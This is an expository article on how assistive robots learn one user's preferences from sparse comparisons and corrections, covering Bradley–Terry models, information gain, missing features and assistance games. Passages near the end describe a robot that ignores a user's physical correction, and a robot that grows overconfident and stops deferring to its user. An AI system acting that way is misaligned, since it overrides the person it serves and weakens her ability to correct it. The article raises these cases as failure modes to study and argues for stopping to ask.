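# Preference learning in assistive robots: adapting to one person from sparse feedback

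## Why a robot that serves one person has few labels

An assistive robot helps a person with daily activities, either physically or through social prompting. Preference learning is the branch of robotics that studies how such a robot learns the way one particular person wants to be helped. It has to work with very little data, because the robot must learn these preferences from the person it helps, who has limited time to answer its questions.

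A robot arm can hand a cup of water to a woman in a wheelchair in many ways. It can move quickly or slowly, approach at chest height or over her lap, and stop at her fingers or wait further away until she reaches for the cup. If she has little strength in her shoulder, she may want the cup low and close. Her neighbour, who uses the same kind of wheelchair but has strong arms and dislikes machinery near his face, wants the arm to stop further away. Both preferences are reasonable, and no single factory setting would suit both people.

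The same holds for other kinds of assistive robot. *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots*, a 2025 University of Washington thesis on robots that feed people with motor impairments, uses "physically assistive robots" to mean machines that help people eat, move about and dress. Some of these are worn, such as a lower-body exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs, so she feels the movement as well as seeing it. Socially assistive robots work through speech, sound and gesture. Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026) describes Paro, a robot seal that reminds elderly people with dementia to drink and take their medicine. It gives the hypothetical example of a 96-year-old user who resists reminders unless they follow a favourite song. Wanting the song first is a preference in the same sense as wanting a cup held at a certain height.

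### The basic terms

A *trajectory* is one complete robot movement or episode. In this example, it runs from the moment the arm lifts the cup to the moment the woman holds it. A *feature* is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its speed or its distance from the user. A *preference* is how a person wants a task done, among the ways that would complete it. Dropping the cup is not a matter of preference, because it fails to complete the task.

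A *reward function* is a rule that gives each trajectory a number, higher for behaviour the person prefers. The simplest kind multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With two features, the duration T in seconds and the gap D in centimetres between cup and hand when the arm stops, it reads

R = w₁T + w₂D.

Suppose movement A takes 4 seconds and stops 20 cm away, while movement B takes 8 seconds and stops 5 cm away. The woman minds each centimetre as much as each second, so both her weights are −1. She scores A at −24 and B at −13, so she prefers B. Her neighbour gives time the same weight but reaches easily, so his weight for distance is only −0.1. He scores A at −6 and B at −8.5, so he prefers A. In this invented example, both people dislike waiting and reaching, but they want different movements because their weights differ.

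A *label* is a recorded judgement of the right output or behaviour for one case, which a system learns from. For example, "B is better than A" is a label that is right for the woman but wrong for her neighbour. *Feedback* is anything a person does that tells the robot how well it is acting, whether by comparison, rating, correction, demonstration or remark. A *query* is a question the robot asks the user, usually about which of several trajectories is better. A *correction* is a physical or verbal intervention that changes what the robot is doing. People do not always answer in line with their own preferences, so the learning software also needs a *choice model*, which is the assumed probability that a person with a given reward function gives a given answer. The *supervisor* is the person whose feedback the robot treats as right, often the user but sometimes a carer, clinician or engineer.

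### The argument from scarcity

Much of modern machine learning depends on large numbers of labels. The argument for learning from one user's feedback is that so many labels cannot exist for that user. This argument has five steps, some better supported than others.

Few people share both an impairment and a setting. *Towards In-Home Deployments* puts the number of people living with significant disability at over a billion, but users differ in diagnosis, remaining strength in each arm, sight, speech, wheelchair, room, table, where the robot stands and much else. Ten such attributes with eight levels each make 8¹⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion, or roughly one for every disabled person. This arithmetic exaggerates the variety, because impairments come in clusters and many attributes don't matter for a task like serving a cup of water. Settings do vary, though, and one lesson in the thesis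 from deploying its feeding robot is that spatial contexts are numerous. A project also reaches few people. In this one, six people used the robot outside the laboratory, and one used it at home, for five days.

A label from one user may be wrong for the next, depending on the feature. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a Stanford thesis on learning reward functions from comparisons, Bıyık (2022) had people compare trajectories of a simulated car. Their preferences varied widely over keeping to the centre of the lane and distance from the edge of the road, but were very similar over speed and avoiding collisions. With a care robot, users would probably agree that the cup should stay upright and not hit them in the face, but differ over its height and pace. If so, the robot can reuse some weights from earlier users and learn only the ones that differ. Designers usually make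 an assumption about how many weights differ between users.

Each label takes somebody effort, and how much depends on the form of feedback and on the person. If a handover takes 10 seconds, watching two and answering takes perhaps 25, so fifty comparisons take about twenty minutes, during which the robot repeatedly moves towards someone who may tire easily. Researchers often avoid this effort by using a *simulated user*, a program that answers queries from a known reward function. This is a good way to check the mathematics, but it yields no labels about a real person's preferences.

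Engineers struggle to write one person's reward function by hand. Bıyık calls designing reward functions extremely challenging for complex tasks and environments. With the cup, an engineer can list plausible features but cannot know how many extra seconds this woman would wait to avoid reaching one centimetre further. The stronger claim, that engineers cannot write the function at all, is an assumption. A menu with three speeds and two heights amounts to a small reward function that the user fills in herself, and the feeding thesis credits customisability with letting users adapt the robot to their surroundings. Menus work when the features are few and the user can name them, but they work badly when her wish is a trade-off between features or concerns something that no engineer thought to measure.

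Judging a movement is often easier than performing it. The traditional way to learn a reward function is from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task. Bıyık gives three reasons why demonstrations tend to be poor: remote control is difficult, robot arms have many joints to coordinate, and people have cognitive limits. Many users of an assistive robot have a more basic difficulty, which is that they cannot handle the cup themselves. Judging may still not be easy. In one of Bıyık's user studies, people taught a robot either by demonstrations alone or by demonstrations followed by comparisons. They rated the robot that had learned from both as better at the task and preferred to teach it that way, but Bıyık found no evidence that they thought this method easier to use. Both methods included demonstrations, so the study did not test comparisons alone. The difficulty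 of judging also depends on which trajectories the robot shows, and an older way of picking queries tended to produce pairs that people could barely tell apart. It is therefore reasonable to assume that judging is easier than performing, but a designer has to check this for each user and each form of feedback.

If all five steps hold, the labels for one user have to come from her or from somebody who speaks for her, and they will be few and mostly judgements. In another of Bıyık's studies, for example, a robot arm learned a version of mini-golf from only 15 queries per model. The two steps most worth questioning are that users differ and that the reward can't be written by hand. If users hardly differed, the robot could learn from other people's data, and if they differed only in ways they could name, they could choose their preferences from a menu.

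### Two senses of "sparse"

Roboticists use the word "sparse" for two shortages, and the remedies are different.

A reward is sparse when the signal of success comes rarely. In reinforcement learning, where a robot improves by trial and error, the robot usually receives a reward at each step and learns to maximize the total. Suppose the arm receives ten commands a second and the handover lasts ten seconds. If the reward is 1 when the woman holds the cup and 0 at every other step, the robot gets one informative number for a hundred commands, and that number doesn't show which commands helped. Engineers therefore run many more attempts, often in simulation, or add smaller rewards along the way, such as one for getting closer to her hand.

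Labels are sparse when people have given few judgements in total. More attempts by the robot do not help. It could rehearse a million handovers overnight without learning whether its user likes the cup held low, because nobody has told it. Labels can be sparse even when feedback is frequent. A user who comments every second during three handovers gives a steady signal but very few labels. In assistive robotics, a shortage of judgements is harder to fix than infrequent feedback, because more computing time cannot make up for it.

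Bıyık points out that a demonstration attaches an action to every state the robot passes through, whereas a comparison shows only that one whole trajectory is better than another. Researchers measure how informative an answer is by its *information gain*, the amount it is expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty about the preference, in bits. An answer to a two-way question provides at most one bit. Fifteen such answers can therefore single out one reward function from at most 2¹⁵, or 32,768, candidates, and reaching that limit requires every question to split the remaining candidates evenly and every answer to be correct.

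### Pooled robot data and the missing person

Robotics has much less data than language models had, which makes it harder for robots to learn from everyone's data at once, as those models did. A *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data collected by teleoperation, in which human operators choose every motion of the robot by remote control, came to about one year. The gap exists because people had already written the books and webpages for their own purposes, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) observes, while a record of a robot's movements and contacts does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator.

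Robot data collections have since grown from about 130,000 episodes for an early model to tens of thousands of hours for recent ones, according to Kadam and Parsa's (2026) survey of 89 works, *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The best-known shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds more than a million trajectories from 21 institutions. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) combines nine open datasets. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what a robot's cameras will see, using 1.52 million episodes of open and proprietary demonstrations from 22 robot platforms. Other groups record people instead of robots. Deng and Zhou (2026) assembled video of human activity in *HumanNet*, and the data for *GEN-1*, a commercial model that Generalist released in April 2026, came from devices that people wore at work and at home.

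| Collection | Size | In years, day and night | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for the DeepSeek V4 models | over 32 trillion tokens | about 180,000 (of reading) | DeepSeek |
| Human video, HumanNet | 1,000,000 hours | 114 | Deng and Zhou |
| Recordings from wearable devices, GEN-1 | over 500,000 hours | 57 | Generalist |
| Package-sorting robots at work, Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 hours | 22 | Goldberg |
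| Pooled demonstrations, 16% of them simulated | 30,110 hours | 3.4 | Davies and colleagues |
| Nine open datasets, over 3,600 hours simulated | over 11,000 hours | 1.3 | *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* |
| Demonstrations for the model π₀ | about 10,000 hours | 1.1 | Kadam and Parsa |

The reading time assumes three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, so it is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of robot motion. Even so, the largest pooled set of robot demonstrations in the table is about 50,000 times smaller than the text. The sorting robots have gathered more data, but on one narrow job.

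Whether the gap matters as much as Goldberg thinks is in dispute. He doubts that simulation or human video can replace real-robot data. He argues that simulated contact is too inexact, since an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it, and that nobody can yet recover precise finger movements from ordinary video. Deng and Zhou, however, report that training on 1,000 hours of first-person human video matched or modestly beat training on 100 hours of real-robot data, though they measured prediction error on held-out data, not whether a robot completed tasks. Generalist had already announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics is "No Longer Limited By Data". For GEN-1, the company claims average success of 99% on several tasks with about one hour of robot data for each. But the company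 tested its own product, and the tasks were jobs like folding boxes and packing phones, which don't involve physically assisting a person.

Even if Generalist is right that the shortage of task data is ending, the woman with the cup is not much better off, because of how these models work. A *vision-language-action model* is a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa write such a policy as π(A | I, ℓ, q), the probability of a block of future actions A given the images I, the instruction ℓ and the robot's joint positions q. No term represents the person the robot serves, so if the woman and her neighbour sit in similar kitchens and both say "bring me the water", the model receives nearly the same input and produces nearly the same movements.

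Those movements come from the demonstrators. Write o for the whole input and d for a demonstrator. A model that imitates its data perfectly converges on

P(A | o) = Σ P(d | o) · P(A | o, d), summed over all demonstrators,

which is a mixture of how they did the task, weighted by how often each appears in situations like this one. Ten times more data gives a better estimate of the mixture. It does not move the mixture towards the woman. The annotations follow the same pattern: where a dataset came without written instructions, Davies and colleagues generated them from a template and the name of the task, so each sample carries a description of *what* the robot was doing and none of who would have wanted it done that way.

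Pooled data can make up for part of the scarcity of settings. In tests of the model π₀.₅ that Kadam and Parsa review, data from other robots and other environments was important for performance in homes the model had never seen. A user can also state a preference in the instruction ℓ, for example by adding "slowly, and lower down", and a system called Hi Robot accepts such open-ended requests and live corrections. But this information still comes from the user, so it is feedback, and whether a given model acts on it has to be tested. Finally, a collection of many users' judgements that recorded who gave each one would be very useful, because a robot could learn from it which preferences are common and start from those with a new user. The makers of the robot collections in the table describe nothing like this. Generalist acknowledges that success in robotics is "ultimately user-defined",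 and lists steering its models towards what users actually want as work still to do.

### What feedback changes

Learning from feedback still requires labels. When the woman picks movement B over movement A, she labels a pair of trajectories, and the robot learns from that label as any other system would. She no longer has to supply the right joint angles for every instant, because she can judge movements that the robot produces by itself. The robot can then produce trajectories easily, but her judgments remain scarce. Each judgment also carries little information. Bıyık warns that a robot may need enormous amounts of data to learn a useful reward function from comparisons, especially without a few demonstrations to start from. He proposes that the robot choose its queries for their expected information gain.

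The forms of feedback differ in how much information they give and what they require of the person. Bıyık describes the six forms from pairwise comparison to hierarchical choice below. The last column lists the abilities each act appears to require, not measured thresholds. The figures in bits are upper limits.

| Form | What the user does | What it tells the robot | What ability it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
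| Demonstration | Steers or guides the robot through the whole task | An action for every moment of one trajectory, mistakes included | Fine control of a joystick or of the arm itself, and practice |
| Pairwise comparison | Watches two trajectories and picks one | Which has the higher reward (1 bit) | Seeing or feeling both, remembering the earlier one, and a two-way signal |
| Best-of-many choice | Picks the best of several trajectories | One winner (2 bits for four options) | Memory for all the options |
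| Ranking | Puts several trajectories in order | The order of every pair among them (4.6 bits for four) | Memory, patience and a consistent order |
| Scale feedback | Moves a slider to show how much better one is | Direction and strength of the preference | A sense of degree, and control of the slider |
| Rating | Calls each trajectory bad, neutral or good | Whether a movement is acceptable at all (1.6 bits) | A standard that stays put from one trial to the next |
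| Hierarchical choice | Picks a trajectory, then picks among ways to continue it | How the preference depends on what has just happened | Attention across linked questions |
| Correction by hand | Pushes or redirects the arm as it moves | Where the movement went wrong, and in which direction to change it | Reach, strength and quick timing |
| Correction or remark in words | Says "slower" or "not so close" | Which feature to change, seldom by how much | Speech or typing, and a word for what is wrong |

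Forms of feedback that require less physical ability generally convey less information. A person with good use of their arms can guide the robot in one movement to show it where the cup should go. A person who can only press a switch or look left or right has to convey the same information one bit at a time, and is likely to depend on the robot most. A carer could answer for her more quickly, but the robot would then learn what the carer thinks she prefers.

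## Theory: how a robot infers a preference from a few answers

Since an answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, the robot has to combine each answer with what it already knows and choose the next question carefully. Most robots that learn from comparisons use the same standard model for both. The model was already routine in 2019, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) still builds on it. The mathematics is short, but it assumes a lot about the person answering.

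### From an answer to a belief

The model starts from the weighted sum in the cup example. Write Φ(ξ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory ξ, and w for the list of weights. Then

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

An engineer usually picks the features beforehand, so the robot only has to learn w.

Under the usual choice model, a person is less likely to pick the worse of two trajectories the larger the gap in reward between them. Roboticists call this the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952:

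P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

The number β, which is zero or more, sets how closely the answers follow the reward. At β = 0 the person answers at random, and at a very large β they almost always pick the movement with the higher reward. In the earlier example, the woman scored one handover 11 points above the other, while her neighbour's scores differed by 2.5. With β = 0.1, she picks her favourite 75% of the time and he picks his 56% of the time. With β = 1, she picks hers more than 99.9% of the time and he picks his 92% of the time.

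The robot keeps a probability for every w it considers possible. Its probabilities before an answer are the *prior*, and those after the answer are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them. For an answer q to a query Q,

P(w | q, Q) ∝ P(q | Q, w) · P(w).

The robot multiplies the probability of each candidate preference by the probability that a person with that preference would have given the answer it received, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

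In a simple example, the robot considers only two candidates, "wants speed" and "wants distance", and treats them as equally likely. It shows its user two new handovers. A is quick and stops close to her, and B is slower and stops further away. A is worth 2 more than B to a user who wants speed, and 1 less than B to a user who wants distance. With β = 1, a user who wants speed picks A with probability 0.88, and one who wants distance picks it with probability 0.27. If she answers A, the probability of "wants speed" rises from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. If she answers B, it falls to 0.14. The robot would learn more from B, because someone who wants speed would seldom choose it.

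With β = 0.5, the two probabilities of choosing A move closer, to 0.73 and 0.38, and the same answer raises the probability of "wants speed" only to 0.66. How much the robot learns from one answer therefore depends on how reliable it assumes the user is.

Real weights vary continuously, so the robot cannot list every candidate. Instead, it samples weight vectors from its current belief and computes the same sums over them.

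### Choosing the next question

Before it asks anything, the robot can work out how much it should expect to learn. It needs a measure of uncertainty, and the standard one is *entropy*. For a two-way answer with probability p of being A,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

This equals 1 bit when the answer is a toss-up and 0 when it is certain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that one can write the information gain of a query as a difference:

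information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer, given w)

H(answer) is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will say. The average that follows is the user's own uncertainty, or how close her answer would be to a coin toss once her weights are fixed. The first term is high and the second is low for a good query, which the user can answer easily but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

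In the example, the robot expects A with probability (0.88 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.57, so its uncertainty is 0.98 bits. The user's uncertainty is 0.53 bits if she wants speed and 0.84 if she wants distance, which averages 0.68. The query's expected information gain is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits.

The table compares this query with three other invented ones, all at β = 1. Its last column gives the score under *volume removal*, an older rule that favours queries whose possible answers all look equally likely to the robot.

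| Query | Reward gap if she wants speed / distance | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | User's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same handover twice | 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A steady cup or a spilt one | +5 / +5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Handovers A and B | +2 / −1 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| A very fast, close handover or a very slow, distant one | +4 / −4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

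Volume removal gives two identical handovers the highest possible score, slightly above a query the robot could learn from. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimization software tended to stop at a suboptimal query. Even then, the robot could end up asking whether someone prefers a reaching speed of 4.9 or 5.1 metres a second, a question that splits the candidates evenly but that nobody can answer. People in their studies found the information-gain queries easier to answer than the volume-removal ones.

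"Easy" here means only that the two movements differ a lot in reward for each kind of user the robot's model includes. It doesn't cover whether the user can see both movements, remember the earlier one or stay awake. A designer can account for such burdens by giving each query a cost c(Q) and having the robot maximize information gain minus cost. Bıyık and colleagues showed that the robot should then stop asking once the best available query has a negative value. Somebody still has to express tiredness in bits, and the rule can treat users unequally. With a cost of 0.1 bits per query, the robot in the example would ask its question if β = 1 but never if β = 0.5, because the question is then worth only 0.09 bits. A user whose answers are noisy, perhaps because a tremor makes her hit the wrong switch, gets fewer questions, although the robot needs more answers from her to reach the same confidence.

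A robot can learn more from a query if the user can also answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues added a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. Setting δ = 1 in the example raises the value of the query from 0.30 to 0.35 bits. An answer of "about equal" lowers the probability that the user wants speed from 0.50 to 0.37, because a user who wants speed has the stronger opinion about this pair and would be less likely to call it a tie.

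The exaggerated pair in the table yields almost three times as much information as A and B, so choosing questions by information gain pushes the robot towards extreme movements. That is a problem when the movement ends near someone's face. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated movements because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe without a filter. They also note that if a filter lets people see only acceptable behaviour, the robot learns a reward function that rates unacceptable behaviour too highly.

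All these methods choose one query at a time, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. A guarantee from Bıyık and colleagues implies that a robot that always takes the best next query needs at most about three times as many queries as the best possible sequence to get 95% of that sequence's information. Computing each query also takes time, during which the user waits. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, reduced the waiting by computing several queries at once. The robot then chooses each query in a batch without knowing the user's answers to the others, so it has to keep the queries different from one another and usually needs more of them in total. For someone who tires quickly, a short pause between questions may be better than extra questions.

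The robot may not need to learn a user's whole reward function to give her a good handover. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes rules that search directly for the best trajectory, which can reduce the number of questions. *CRED* (2026) still uses information gain but also designs the surroundings in which the robot asks its questions. In the cup example, that might mean moving a table so that speed and distance conflict.

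### How many answers the robot needs

A handover with three settings (speed, height and stopping distance) and three levels for each has 27 configurations and 351 possible pairs. At 25 seconds a pair, comparing them all would take almost two and a half hours.

Five error-free yes/no answers could in theory identify the favourite among 27 configurations, since 2⁵ = 32, but comparisons between single configurations rarely halve the candidates. If the robot assumes no connection between configurations, each comparison rules out only one possible favourite, and finding the winner takes 26 comparisons. The weighted sum reduces this number by assuming that each setting contributes to the reward separately, so a user who prefers slow to fast at one height prefers it at every height. The robot can then find the best level of each setting in two comparisons, or six for all three settings. This shortcut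 depends on the assumption, which is wrong for someone who likes a quick handover when the cup stops far away and a slow one when it comes close.

Identifying one of 27 equally likely configurations takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits. At 0.30 bits per answer, the robot needs about 16 answers, which takes less than seven minutes. With β = 0.5, each answer provides only 0.09 bits, so the robot needs about fifty. Both figures are rough, because there may be a better query than A and B, and because each new answer tends to add less information as the robot learns. Still, they suggest that a system like this should need tens of answers to learn a few settings, and that the number depends more on how noisy the user's answers are than on refining how the robot chooses queries.

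### What the choice model assumes about the user

In the model, β and the size of the weights appear only as a product. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that doubling every weight and halving β therefore leaves all the choice probabilities the same. From choices alone, the robot cannot distinguish a woman who cares a great deal but answers carelessly from one who cares little but answers carefully. The usual remedy is to limit the length of w, which removes the mathematical ambiguity but doesn't tell the robot which woman it is serving. The robot can still learn the ratios between her weights, which are enough to pick a handover, but not the strength of her wishes. If she and her carer disagree about how high to hold the cup, their answers provide no common scale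 for weighing one wish against the other.

Most systems set β in advance, and the effect of an error in β grows with each answer. If the user's true β is 0.5 but the robot assumes 1, three A answers in a row raise the robot's estimated probability that the user wants speed to 0.97. With the correct β, it would be only 0.88.

Bayes' rule in this simple form also treats each answer as independent of the others once w is known, an assumption that Bıyık and colleagues state. If the robot asks the woman about A and B twice and she answers A both times, its belief in "wants speed" is 0.77 after the first answer and 0.91 after the second. But if she was only repeating herself to be consistent, the second answer added no information and the belief should have stayed at 0.77. Tiredness can also make answers dependent, since a tired person may press the same switch until the session ends. Her preference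 may also change between morning and evening. *APReL* lists reward functions that change over time among its planned extensions.

A reward function ranks all trajectories in one order, but a person's choices may not fit any such order. Suppose the woman judges each pair by whatever difference strikes her most. She picks A over B because it is quicker, B over C because it stops closer, and C over A because it is lower. No reward function can give the handover she chose the higher reward in all three pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives this set of choices its highest probability, one in eight, when all three handovers have equal reward. If she keeps making these choices, the robot will infer that she is indifferent, although she has a definite reason for each one.

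Merker and colleagues relax this part of the model by giving each feature its own β. A β of zero means the person ignored that feature while answering. Their robot uses a few demonstrations to sort the features into those the person taught well, those she neglected and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its belief about the neglected ones and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. When the robot then chooses queries by information gain, it automatically favours queries about the neglected features. It can also name the neglected feature and ask her to concentrate on it. In simulation, resetting the beliefs this way improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13% over the standard method after five queries.

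When the robot names a feature, the model assumes that the person ignores all others, but one of the 12 people in the study was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest, and another preferred to balance the features herself. The limit on the length of w also caused a problem. As simulated answers strengthened the weight of a named feature, the other weights had to shrink, and when only one feature had been neglected, the learned behaviour improved at first and then got worse. Using a large language model to estimate which features are irrelevant adds a risk when the robot serves one person. The estimates presumably reflect what tends to matter to people in general, so if this user has an unusual concern, the robot may start by assigning it a very low probability.

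### Wishes for which the robot has no feature

So far, the true weights have been among the candidates. Now suppose the woman wants the arm to stay away from her face, which the robot doesn't measure. Handover A is quicker than B and, unlike B, doesn't pass close to her face, so she picks A. The robot measures only speed and stopping distance, so it treats her answer as evidence that she wants speed. The probability it assigns to "wants speed" rises to 0.77 after one such answer, 0.91 after two, 0.97 after three and 0.997 after five. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the candidates on the list, so it can't reveal that the list is wrong. As long as the quicker handover also clears her face, more answers make the robot more certain of the wrong preference. When she moves to another chair, the quicker route may pass right by her face.

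Bobu and colleagues observed this with a real robot arm. They asked 12 people to guide the arm so that the cup it carried stayed away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficient movement, height above the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, some demonstrations also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from these with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop.

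Their remedy is to estimate β along with the weights. If the robot has the right feature, some set of weights explains the person's behaviour well and β comes out high. If the feature is missing, her behaviour looks close to random under any weights, and β comes out low. From a different starting position, where keeping clear of the body had little to do with the laptop, the method correctly gave low confidence to every explanation. It fails when a known feature is correlated with the missing one, which is also when the mistake is hardest to notice. They expect this to get worse as robots consider more kinds of reward function, because almost any single input will then fit one of them.

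A low β can also mean that the robot defines a feature differently from the user. For "close to the table", the software added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal movement dropped to the tabletop at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot therefore treated a single demonstration as unreliable and needed all 12 to identify the preference.

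For corrections by hand, the authors estimate β from effort. Let u be the person's push and u* the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. Then

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of directions in which she can push and λ is the weight the model puts on her effort. A push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, so β is high and the robot learns from it. A push that goes mostly sideways but lowers the cup a little was probably meant for something else, so β is low and the robot mostly ignores it. In a study with 12 people, this reduced unintended learning when they corrected something the robot had no feature for, and made no significant difference when it did have the feature.

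The method works poorly for some users of assistive robots. A woman with a tremor or a weak shoulder also pushes inefficiently, and the formula cannot distinguish her lack of control from a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should stop and ask when it cannot explain the person's input, but that an assistive robot might ignore the correction and continue. This protects the learned weights, but the arm keeps moving past the woman's face after she has tried to push it away, even though she is supposed to supervise it. Stopping to ask seems the better default in assistive work too.

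Once the robot knows that it is missing a feature, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the *feature trace* for this, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) developed it further. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from right beside her face to a comfortable distance. The feature keeps falling along the path, so every earlier point ranks above every later one, and a trace of 20 points contains 190 comparisons. Scoring each point would take far more effort, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

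This uses a person's time efficiently, but she has to realize which feature is missing and be able to guide the arm, by hand or through another interface. A carer who knows what bothers her could trace the path for her. Bobu and colleagues found that non-experts could teach useful features in a simulated environment. The advantage over learning directly from demonstrations was less clear when the robot had only novices' noisier features from which to learn a whole reward function.

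Sometimes the robot has the right feature, but a weighted sum can't represent the preference. A linear reward for height can favour only the highest or the lowest cup, never one in the middle. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) replaced the sum with a *Gaussian process*, a flexible curve or surface, assuming only that similar movements have similar rewards. They still chose queries by information gain. In the mini-golf study, the best shot often needed a medium angle or speed. After 15 queries to each of ten people, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of their answers to new questions, compared with 62% for the linear model. These accuracy figures are imprecise because each person answered only five test questions, but people also rated the Gaussian process's shots higher, at 6.9 out of 9 compared with 3.4 for the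 linear model's.

A Gaussian process can represent a preference for medium height, but it cannot respond to a face if none of its features measures one, and it becomes slow when there are many features. Neural networks can learn from raw measurements instead of chosen features, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical to select queries for them by information gain. However, as Bobu and colleagues explain, a flexible enough model finds many explanations for the same behaviour. For example, a person who steers a cup around a laptop might want to protect the laptop, keep the cup upright or simply see a curved path. Ruling out the wrong explanations takes a lot of varied input, and one user of an assistive robot can provide little. A practical system therefore probably has to start with a broad list of chosen features and let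 her say when none of them covers what she cares about.

### Assistance games

In the standard model, the user only answers the robot's questions, and the robot only learns from those answers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a broader problem, now called an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and are both rewarded according to the human's reward function. The human knows this function, but the robot has only a prior over it. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that together earn the most reward.

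The game has no separate phase for questions. The robot asks, watches or waits when this raises the expected reward, and otherwise gets on with the task. It therefore values a question by how much reward it expects the answer to add. In the example with two candidate users, a robot that must act without asking should choose A, which is on average worth (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5 more than B. If it asks first and follows her answer, the expected advantage over B rises to 0.75, so the question adds about 0.25 per handover. If the effort of answering is as bad for her as losing 2 units of reward, the question makes up for it after about eight handovers. The question's information gain, by contrast, is 0.30 bits however many drinks she will take.

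Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the most useful demonstration generally differs from what a person would do if she were acting alone, because a good teacher takes account of what the robot will infer. If the robot under-reacts, the woman might push the cup down 15 cm so that the robot lowers it by 5 cm. A robot that allows for this exaggeration can learn faster, but one that takes her push literally will bring the cup too low. A robot that expects a lesson can also make the opposite mistake when she has only nudged the arm out of her way. Partly for this reason, Bobu and colleagues do not model the interaction as a game, and assume that someone who demonstrates or corrects does not work out how the robot will respond.

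The game makes strong assumptions about the human. It assumes that she knows her own reward function from the start, whereas a new user may find out how she likes a cup handed over only by trying it. It also assumes that her reward function stays fixed, that she chooses her actions well, and that both players can rely on each other to follow the agreed strategy. She sees the state of the world and what the robot does, so the game excludes outcomes she cannot observe. The basic game includes only one human, so it cannot represent a carer who wants something different. Researchers can relax each of these assumptions, but doing so makes the problem harder, and even the basic version is too hard to solve exactly for most real tasks.

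Missing features are also a problem in an assistance game, where they affect who is in control. The robot defers to the user because it is unsure what she wants, so it has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain. After the five answers that were really about her face, the robot gives "wants speed" a probability of 0.997. If it asked once more and she chose B, the probability would fall only to 0.98 and the robot would still choose A. No single answer could change its choice, so asking has no immediate value. She would have to contradict it four times in a row before it switched to B, the slower handover, which would still pass close to her face.

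## Simulation: tests with programmed users

Researchers can't measure the woman's true weights, so they can't check directly whether the robot has learned them. With a simulated user, they write the true reward function into the program and can compare it with what the robot learned. The simulated user's answers are also instant and free. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard simulated tests for learning from comparisons, explains that real people would be the ideal judges, but trying out many methods on them would take too long. It scores a method by dividing the true reward a robot earns after learning from comparisons by the true reward it earns when it has direct access to the reward function. A score of 1 means the robot earned the same reward both ways.

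### Learning a reward with a neural network

Most of these tests use a neural network instead of a weighted sum of chosen features. The network takes the robot's state and action at one instant and returns a number, and the reward of a short clip is the sum of these numbers. This reward function only scores movements, so the robot must also learn to produce high-scoring ones through reinforcement learning. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) described a version of this process in *PEBBLE*, which *B-Pref* later used as a baseline.

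1. The robot explores without any feedback. It earns an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this step, the first clips would show random twitching, which a user could hardly judge.
2. The software picks pairs of clips, usually those whose answer it is least able to predict, and the user says which of each pair is better.
3. The software adjusts the reward network until the user's answers become likely under the Bradley–Terry model.
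4. It recalculates the reward of everything the robot has done so far, so that old experience stays useful under the new reward.
5. The robot practises with the new reward for a while, and then the software returns to step 2.

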